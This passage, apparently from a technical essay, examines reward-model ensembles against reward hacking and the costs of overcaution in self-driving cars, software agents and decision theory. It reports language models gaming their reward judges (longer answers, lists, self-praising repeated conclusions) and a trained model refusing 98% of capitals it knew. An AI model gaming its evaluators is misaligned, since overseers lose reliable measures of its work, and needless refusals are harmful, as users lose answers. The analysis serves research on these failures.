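The mean selects the exploit, while both conservative objectives select the sound answer.

According to Coste and colleagues, the worst-case objective prevents overoptimisation as long as, for each answer, at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the true reward. This condition ensures only that an answer is at least as good as its lowest score. Quality can still fall while that score rises, for instance if the system moves from an answer worth 9 with a lowest score of 5 to one worth 6 with a lowest score of 6.

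To measure true quality cheaply, Coste and colleagues followed earlier work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton and used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences. All five used the same data and differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. In a second condition, they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

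With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With reversed labels, the gain was up to about 75%. All three objectives achieved gains of this size, so much of the benefit came from having several models. But of the three, only the mean overoptimised when labels were reversed.

In reinforcement learning, the conservative objectives reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered performance a lot.

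These results probably overstate the benefit of ensembles. Human raters share habits, such as preferring longer answers, that every member could learn, whereas randomly reversed labels contain no such pattern.

### Reward models with the same pretraining

Later in 2023, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles trained on human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

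The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed much more on answers that a search had selected. When one reward model picked the best of n answers, models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate its choice, while models with different pretraining scored it much lower. Fine-tuning builds on features learned in pretraining, so reward models with the same features probably extrapolate to unfamiliar answers in similar ways.

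Ensembles with different pretraining seeds therefore worked better. With the largest reward models, the summaries of Reddit posts that these ensembles selected beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score worked worse overall than the other rules, although conservative rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on this task.

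Preference training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the model's predictions. It also doesn't change which answer has the highest mean score across the ensemble, but it can affect the minimum. If one member's scores for a prompt are all ten points lower than the others', the minimum is always that member's score. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

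Five exploits survived even in ensembles with different pretraining:

- An assistant model wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the posts.
- Summaries of news articles trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- The news summaries also left out numbers.

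Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so taking the lowest score would not have helped much. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline answers but underestimate it far from their training data, where all members may make the same mistake.

### When agreement hides an error

The reward models in both studies were small by current standards. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, approached the problem mathematically in August 2026. They write judge j's score for an answer as

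score = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is the judge's constant offset for the prompt, and eⱼ is an error that varies from answer to answer. The offset doesn't affect which answer has the highest mean, but the error does.

If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

When the judges have the same offset, their expected disagreement, measured as the variance of their scores around the mean, is

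σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four judges and a correlation of 0.5, the mean's error variance is 0.625σ², the same as with 1.6 independent judges. If the correlation rises to 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.925σ², but disagreement among the judges falls from 0.375σ² to 0.075σ². As with the correlated speed readings, closer agreement makes the judges look more reliable than they are.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge gives long answers an extra point, long answers may be better, or the judges may share a bias. The scores are identical in both cases, so no way of combining them can distinguish the two.

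They also limit how much damage a search can do. If the system chooses the best of K answers and large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the mean score overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

√(2v · log K)

on average, apart from the constant offset. Here v bounds the spread of the mean's error, and equals its variance if the errors are normal. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this amount. With v = 0.625, the limit on the overstatement is 2.1 points for 32 answers and 3.4 for 12,500. Searching 390 times as many answers therefore raises the limit by only 65%.

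The assumption about large errors matters because reward hacking often depends on errors that are rare but large. Suppose all the judges overrate 1 answer in 1,000 by 10 points and are otherwise right. The variance is about 0.1, and using it for v would give a limit of 1.2 points on the average overstatement when choosing among 1,000 answers. But 1,000 answers include at least one overrated answer 63% of the time, so if such an answer is always chosen when present, the average overstatement is 6.3 points.

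Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that the variance alone doesn't establish their assumption, and derive a second limit for errors with a known maximum size. On real data, that limit was too loose to be useful with their 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that they would need about 100,000.

They also tested reward models from several families. Four of them together were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidate answers from one small language model, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80, but the loss of quality only fell from 1.80 to 1.62. Results for a second language model were similar. A weakness of these comparisons is that they relied on another learned judge to measure quality. On open-ended prompts, the scores of two such judges were negatively correlated.

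### The mean against the minimum

A further experiment by Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining five judges on 120 school maths problems, with 32 candidate answers each. At least one candidate was correct for 44 of the problems. The best single judge selected a correct answer for 9 problems, the mean for 12, and both the minimum and a variance penalty for 13. The one-problem difference between the mean and the minimum is too small to show that the minimum is better. The chosen answer's score also overstated its quality more under the minimum than under the mean.

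In another test, the minimum performed worse than the mean. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a reward model with eight copies of some layers, let the copies specialise, and then averaged their weights into a single network. They compared it with ensembles of four reward models with different random seeds. They used each method to train a language model with reinforcement learning, and GPT-4.1 nano judged the resulting answers.

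| Opponent of the merged model | Merged model wins | Ties | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Worst case | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The worst-case ensemble did worst of the three. A weaker version of the merged model lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won, but still beat the worst-case ensemble by 27.0% to 9.6%. The merged model needs no more computing resources to run than a single reward model, while the ensemble took about four times as long to score answers. The merged model's gold scores still declined after their peak, so some reward hacking remained.

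Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical account of when each rule makes sense. All three objectives are limits or approximations of one formula:

−β · log(average of e^(−Rᵢ/β)).

The result approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty. The mean is then enough when a strong penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour, while the minimum is suitable when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong.

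For the exploit in the earlier example, the formula gives 7.2 when β is 10, 3.6 when β is 1, and 2.8 when β is 0.5. The variance penalty approximates this formula with λ = 1/(2β), but setting λ too high can push the score below that of every model in the ensemble. When β is 0.5, and λ is therefore 1, the penalty lowers the score to −0.2, although the lowest score from the five reward models is 2.

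A system can also ignore answers on which judges disagree. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small language model on medical questions with two judges from different companies. Averaging the judges' ratings gave a final score of 0.307, below the 0.339 achieved with the best single judge. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. This method resembles Boeing's redesigned MCAS, which does nothing when its two sensors disagree. Excluding disagreements can't remove an answer that both judges overrate.

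### Judges that make the same mistake

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked a language model whether its own solutions to maths problems were correct and used its log-probability of answering "Yes" as the training reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model learned to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion.

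Adding three evaluators from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. The ensemble averaged log-probabilities, which already gives a very low score a lot of weight. If three evaluators assign an answer a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the average corresponds to a probability of 31%. The extra weight didn't help because most of the evaluators rewarded the same empty phrases.

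Evaluators can also all be too lenient without making the same mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. In every family of judges, the most common error was accepting an incomplete task, and wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. Taking the minimum of the judges' scores would catch the incomplete tasks that at least one judge rejects, but these figures don't show how many there are.

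Optimisation can amplify shared errors in the cautious direction too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Among the 750 training questions, Llama had correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, but a strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

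With a majority vote of five equally strict judges, the two language models in the study still refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, because the judges rejected the same correct answers. Using the lowest of the five scores with the same threshold would have rejected at least as many correct answers, since one low score would have been enough.

### What a minimum over similar judges can stop

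Under the minimum rule, an exploit works only if every reward model overrates it. This protects against flaws specific to individual models, such as an odd preference learned from noisy labels. It doesn't protect against features that all the models overrate, such as long answers or confident phrases, and the agent is more likely to find one of these the longer it searches.

More varied reward models share fewer weaknesses. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over models trained on different subsets of the data. This should help with random errors, but every subset still contains the same raters' habits. A designer could instead assume the worst about everything the data do not determine, but *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that every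 policy that takes even one action outside the data then looks equally bad.

Information from outside the ensemble can help with errors that all the judges share. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of training problems, accuracy declined only slightly and the collapse did not occur. It isn't obvious why so few answers were enough, and they tested this only on maths problems with a single correct answer.

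Another approach is to penalise unfamiliar answers even if every reward model scores them highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts these features poorly for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. On school maths problems, accuracy with the reward model alone reached 79.3% but fell to 71.5% when the model chose from 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1%.

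On harder reasoning problems from outside the training data, the result from using the reward model alone fell to 1.7%. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1%. Being cautious when reward models disagree could not have revealed that the reward model was making the results worse, because there was only one.

Before relying on the minimum score, a designer can optimise against each judge separately and have the other judges score the resulting answers, as Eisenstein and colleagues did with their reward models. If any of the other judges gives an exploit a low score, the minimum will block it. People still need to check the answers that all the judges rate highly, because the agent will learn to produce those.

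## What overcaution costs

The motorway example has already shown that the fourth premise, that needless caution is cheap beside a miss, doesn't hold everywhere.

A cautious action is overcautious when it does more harm than it can be expected to prevent. A false alarm isn't always overcautious. Suppose the database agent asks for confirmation before every deletion, which takes the user two minutes, and one deletion in a thousand would otherwise destroy a live database that takes 100 hours to rebuild. Each request then saves six minutes on average, three times as long as it takes, although 999 in a thousand are false alarms. If a fresh backup cut the rebuilding time to one hour, the same request would save less than four seconds on average and would be overcautious. A reaction to a real hazard can also be overcautious, for example if a car brakes at full force when easing off the accelerator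 would have been enough.

Different kinds of overcaution harm different people. Sudden braking can hurt the people in the car and those behind it. Unnecessary stops and refusals waste people's time or deny them a service they were relying on. People also learn to ignore a safeguard or switch it off when it often gives false alarms. This loss of trust is the hardest harm to measure, because a later accident will look like a failure to detect the hazard rather than a result of earlier false alarms.

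### Unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas

In late 2021 a growing number of Tesla drivers complained that their cars had braked on open highways for no visible reason, a problem known as phantom braking. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in February 2022. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints about Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. By May the number had reached 758, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla (2022). The investigation eventually covered about 695,000 cars.

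The braking happened while drivers were using cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems. It did not come from automatic emergency braking, a separate function that also sounds a warning. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

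NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts about 25,900 incidents from complaints and Tesla's records, but no collisions. New reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the hazard it could demonstrate was low. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the vehicles behind did not come close enough to hit them. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) made the decision public on 2 July. NHTSA added that closing the case was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

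A rough calculation shows why such braking rarely ends in a crash. A car that loses 15 mph over two seconds brakes at about 3.4 metres per second squared. If the driver behind does nothing meanwhile, the gap shrinks by about 7 metres. At 70 mph, someone following two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres. Someone following half a second behind has only 16 metres, and would hit the slower car a little over a second after the braking ended if neither driver reacted. The premise held up well here, but partly because a person in the Tesla could cancel the braking almost at once.

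The fall in complaints is harder to interpret. Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 meant to reduce unexpected braking, and they may well have worked. But NHTSA found that complaints had risen around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and several media reports. Some of the later decline could therefore be due to fading publicity, or to drivers no longer using cruise control on roads where their cars had braked unexpectedly.

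NHTSA does not name a cause, but it notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. If that change was responsible, the cars braked needlessly because they had lost a second kind of sensor, not because they deferred to the more cautious of two. The timing alone doesn't establish this, and the document doesn't describe how the software weighed its inputs.

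Emergency braking is usually harder than the braking in the Tesla complaints, so the finding of low hazard may not apply to it. *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers filed a legal complaint after cars with automatic emergency braking suddenly stopped without warning, in one case on a motorway at 100 km/h. The cause was still unknown in July 2026, when France's transport ministry was investigating possible software or sensor faults.

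### Injuries from hard braking

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, provides clearer evidence of harm to others. NHTSA began investigating it in May 2024, after two of its modified Toyota Highlanders braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind and were hurt, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026). Zoox recalled 258 cars in March 2025 to fix the braking, and NHTSA later closed the case, concluding that a software update had solved the problem. But Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

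Hard braking can also injure people without a collision. In US workplace safety records, TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, mostly sprains, back pain and whiplash from sudden braking or swerving. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles, so the increase doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous per mile.

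The abrupt stops had different causes. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175 days of work. The detection was right, and a gentler stop might have hit a child. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports that another Waymo driver, in Phoenix, missed more than 150 days after unexplained braking. Zoox drivers described stops for road debris that did not exist, which would be false alarms. Some abrupt stops were "nogo" events, in which the whole automated system shuts down because of an internal problem.

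Only the stops for imaginary debris resemble the exit-lane sign case, in which a wrong reading called for too much caution. The reports don't show whether one sensor overruled the others in those stops. A car that relied on a single camera would also brake for debris that only the camera detected. The shutdowns result from how the fallback works. When a system's confidence drops at high speed, it could slow down gradually if its brakes and steering still work, instead of stopping as fast as it can.

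### Stopping in a live lane

In September 2026, several outlets reported on two fatal crashes from the previous October in which a Tesla had stopped completely on a freeway. According to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, a lorry hit one car in Florida and pushed it into a second lorry, and a pickup truck hit the other from behind in Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. The investigation NHTSA had just closed did not cover these cars because they were 2020 models.

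In both cases Tesla reported to the regulator that driver assistance was engaged and that the car's speed was zero. "Engaged" covers any use within 30 seconds of the impact, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, so it doesn't establish that the system stopped the car. The police in Florida could not explain the stop, and Tesla has kept its data confidential, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*. A false detection may have stopped the car. The driver may also have braked, or have stopped responding, in which case a driver-assistance system might have halted the car on purpose. Until the data are public, the cause of the stops remains unclear, though the crashes show how dangerous it is to stand still on a freeway.

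A similar stop by a Waymo has a known cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. The car stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where the road has no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to pass and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck reported back pain. The Waymo had stopped as a precaution because it had reached the limits of what it was allowed to do, not because its sensors had misread anything.

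Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes, including this one, that involved driverless Waymos and caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in half of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a red light. Other drivers caused most of the 78 crashes. In nearly all the crashes where the Waymo may have been at fault, it had been too cautious. But only a couple of crashes followed possible phantom braking, including one where the car had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

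The review also describes two accidents that show how hard it can be to identify the cautious action after a crash. In 2023 another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked hard, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. In November 2025 a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo in Arizona, and the car stopped with a wheel on his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes. Pulling over is normally safer than blocking a lane, and staying put is normally safer than moving when someone may be under the car, but each default hurt someone here because the car had not located the person.

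### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, some during a ride (Mijares Torres, 2025, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Bloomberg).

Waymo gives its own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. As the power cut went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

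Each request was reasonable, because a dark junction is a real hazard and asking for help takes only a few seconds when staff answer quickly. But suppose staff can answer 600 requests an hour and the fleet normally sends 300. If a power cut raises that to 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, a car that asks for help blocks the street for an hour while it waits for an answer, even though no car has become more cautious.

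The stops also happened together, which can do damage that their average frequency doesn't show. If 1,000 cars each spend a thousandth of their time stopped unnecessarily, and do so independently, one car is stopped on average, and the chance of more than ten being stopped at once is about one in 100 million. If a shared event stops all of them for a thousandth of the time, the average is the same, but the city sometimes has 1,000 stopped cars. Common-cause failures, like those that make several sensors miss a hazard, can also make a whole fleet cautious at the same moment.

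Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. The power cut had also knocked out mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. Needless caution would then harm people who had never chosen to ride in a robotaxi.

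Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, a change announced in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). A dark signal is less suspicious when a car has data showing that the whole district has lost power. Waymo has not said how many requests its cars sent or how often staff told a car to wait, so outsiders can't tell what share of the requests was unnecessary.

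### One second in Tempe

The 2018 crash of an Uber test car shows what can happen when designers try too hard to avoid false alarms. On the evening of 18 March, the car, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) say this crash and the one in which the Cruise car dragged a woman were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down self-driving programmes.

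According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing about 44 mph. Over the next four seconds the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

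With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that the car was about to hit her. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", for this situation because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and looked for a way around it, or until the human operator took over.

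When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The car was programmed to brake hard at that point only if this could still prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

When the software recognised the danger, the car was doing about 43 mph and was roughly 22 metres from her. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph, with a fifth of the energy, ignoring the short time that brakes need to respond. But the car needed about 26 metres to stop, and Uber's designers had ruled out hard braking when it could only reduce the harm, so the car would not have braked hard even without the pause.

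Milder braking in response to the early, uncertain readings would have done more. Braking at 1.8 metres per second squared from the first radar detection would have been enough to stop in time. A car could at least slow down while its software keeps changing its classification of an object that might be crossing, although a car that stopped for every unidentified object near the road would be useless.

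Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the self-driving system was in control, which removed a separate check. In Volvo's simulations for the investigation, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the operator, who had been looking at a phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The pause was one cause among several, but it shows that false alarms can indirectly lead to misses when designers weaken a safeguard to make it tolerable.

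### Confirmation requests that nobody reads

A software agent that is too cautious usually asks an unnecessary question or refuses a harmless request. In a 2026 example, a language model that Yue and Vance trained with a strict judge refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. Its refusals protected nobody and deprived users of answers the model could have given correctly.

Unnecessary questions can also lead users to stop reading confirmation requests, which work only if users read them. The agent that stops if any of 15 models classifies a database as live would flag 98.4% of live databases, but also 69% of staging copies. The best single model would flag 90.5% of live databases and 9.5% of staging copies, assuming it is wrong equally often about both.

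Suppose users catch the mistake whenever they read a request. If they read a fraction *a* of the 15-model agent's requests and a fraction *b* of the single model's, the two agents save 0.984*a* and 0.905*b* of the live databases, respectively. The 15-model agent is better only if *a* is at least 92% of *b*. It interrupts users about seven times as often when they are deleting staging copies, which very likely lowers the share of requests they read by at least 8%. If they read 90% of the single model's requests but only half of the 15-model agent's, the single model saves 81% of the live databases and the 15-model agent saves 49%.

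These reading rates are invented, but the threshold of 92% doesn't depend on them. When extra signals improve detection by only a few percentage points, the loss of user attention can easily outweigh the gain. An agent can avoid much of this loss by choosing a cautious action that doesn't need an answer. Railway's 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect interrupts nobody, and it works even if the user approved the deletion without reading the request.

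Drivers can lose patience in the same way, and a driver who turns off emergency braking after a few phantom stops won't have it when a child runs into the road. The Tesla records can't show how often drivers do this, because people don't file complaints about a function they have switched off.

### Waymo's crash rate

Driverless Waymos sometimes stop when they shouldn't, but Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that they crashed less often than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

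| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Waymo hits a vehicle from behind | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |

The rear-end crashes are the most useful data for judging overcaution. If Waymo's cars braked needlessly often enough to outweigh their advantages, other drivers should run into them more often than they run into each other. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this, although their estimate is based on 13 crashes and doesn't quite rule out a slightly higher rate. A car has much less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the car in front, so the smaller improvement in this category isn't evidence of excessive braking. Less needless braking might still have prevented some of the 13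 crashes.

The comparison has other limits. It leaves out freeways, where the stops described earlier did the most harm. Crash rates don't measure blocked streets or lost time. Nearly half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, which helps explain why injury crashes were 81% rarer. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and there was too little driving in Austin to conclude much.

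This evidence can't settle which rule for combining signals is best. Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in their sensors, their attention and where they go, and the study didn't vary how the cars handle disagreement between sensors. It shows that a car can be cautious enough to make serious mistakes by stopping and still crash far less than people do, but not that the caution prevents crashes or that a majority rule would have done worse. Comparing Waymo with its competitors wouldn't help much, even if their rules were public. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the other companies don't publish how far their cars drive without a human driver, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

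Comparing two rules directly on the road would take many years. Suppose one rule led to 10% fewer crashes than the other. At Waymo's crash rate, each rule would need about 1.2 billion miles of driving for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025, so testing both rules at that pace would have taken about 13 years. A company could learn much faster by logging each time a different rule would have made the car brake during normal driving, then checking the recordings for a real hazard. This would measure both kinds of error for each rule, but it couldn't show how the drivers behind would have reacted.

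## Worst case or expected cost: when the cautious signal should decide

Even if a company knew how many misses and false alarms each rule produces, it would still have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to prevent one miss. Decision theory has two main principles for such choices. Under maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in a 1950 book, the agent picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Under the expected-cost principle, it weights the cost of each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the lowest average cost.

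For a choice between caution and carrying on, the expected-cost principle comes down to one comparison. Let p be the probability of a hazard, M the harm from a miss that caution would have prevented, and F the cost of needless caution. Carrying on costs pM on average and caution costs (1 − p)F, so caution is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > F / M.

The left side is the odds of a hazard. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, caution is better on average once the odds exceed 1 to 1,000.

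The minimum rule resembles maximin, but it guards only against missing a lower speed limit, while maximin also takes into account the harm of braking for a limit that doesn't apply. On the motorway, the worst outcome of staying at 108 km/h is hitting a road worker, and the worst outcome of braking to 30 is a lorry hitting the car from behind. Both can kill, so maximin doesn't clearly support the minimum rule there.

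### The job in Chicago

The economist John Harsanyi considered maximin irrational because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is, so anyone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) criticises the philosopher John Rawls, who had built a theory of justice on the principle. In its first example, someone in New York is offered a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

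Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but only when minimizing expected cost would lead to much the same decisions. The database agent is an example, because it should usually ask before deleting under either principle.

Airlines know how often planes crash, but an agent may face hazards whose probability nobody has measured. Rawls objected to using probabilities without evidence behind them. Harsanyi answered that nobody can avoid doing so. Someone who must choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins and getting $100 if the candidate loses treats the outcome they choose as at least 50% likely. Someone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain, which is hard to justify.

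This answer is convincing for a single choice but less so for several choices together. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because red and black can't both have a chance below a half.

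Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that a journal published in 1989, gave such preferences a precise form. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions acts as if they had a set of probability models C, and values each action f at

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

which is the action's expected utility under the least favourable model. One of the conditions is what Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion: if two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. If C contains one model, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible model, the rule is maximin.

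Suppose an agent knows only that the probability of a hazard lies between 0.1% and 5%. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, the expected cost is at most 0.999F for caution and at most 0.05M for carrying on. Under this rule, the agent should therefore be cautious if a miss costs more than about 20 times as much as a false alarm. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a later paper on the same theory, calls a choice "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every model in the set. Here, carrying on is objectively rational if the ratio of M to F is below 19, and caution is if the ratio is above 999. Between those ratios, which choice is better depends on the model, and choosing by the lowest expected utility favours caution in nearly all cases.

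Harsanyi could still object that this agent acts as if the probability were 5%, which is true for this one decision. Using a range at least requires the designer to state how much is unknown, but someone has to choose its upper end, and an upper end of 100% brings back the problem of the Chicago job.

### Weighing each signal by its error rates

When a designer has measured how often each signal errs, the agent can calculate the odds. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best way to combine yes-or-no detectors whose errors are independent. If a detector warns of a share d of real hazards and raises false alarms in a share f of safe situations, then

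- a warning multiplies the odds of a hazard by d / f, and
- silence multiplies them by (1 − d) / (1 − f).

The agent starts from the odds before any signal, multiplies them by one factor per detector, and compares the result with F / M. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that catches 99% of hazards multiplies the odds of a hazard by 99 when it warns and divides them by 99 when it is silent. A detector that catches only 60% still multiplies the odds by 60 when it warns, but divides them by only about 2.5 when it is silent.

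Familiar voting rules are special cases of the rule that minimizes expected cost. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) explain in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that, for identical detectors, the best rule is to act when at least k of n warn. The costs, the error rates and the prior odds determine k. If one detector is much more accurate than the rest, the best rule can be to follow that detector alone.

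Chair and Varshney's rule makes the best use of the votes, but a camera casts the same vote whether it is 51% or 99% sure of a pedestrian. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, note that a system with access to the underlying measurements may do better. The error rates used in the rule must also include transmission errors. If a link flips 1% of messages, false alarms from the 60% detector become twice as common, and by Abdelkader and colleagues' formula the factor for its warning falls from 60 to about 30.

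### One warning, two silent signals

Suppose a hazard has a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An agent has three independent signals for it, each with a 1% false-alarm rate. One warns and two are silent.

If each signal detects 99% of hazards, the odds become

(1/99) × 99 × (1/99) × (1/99) = 1/9,801.

Caution then pays only if a miss costs over about 9,800 times as much as a false alarm. If each signal detects only 60% of hazards, the odds are

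(1/99) × 60 × 0.404 × 0.404 ≈ 1/10,

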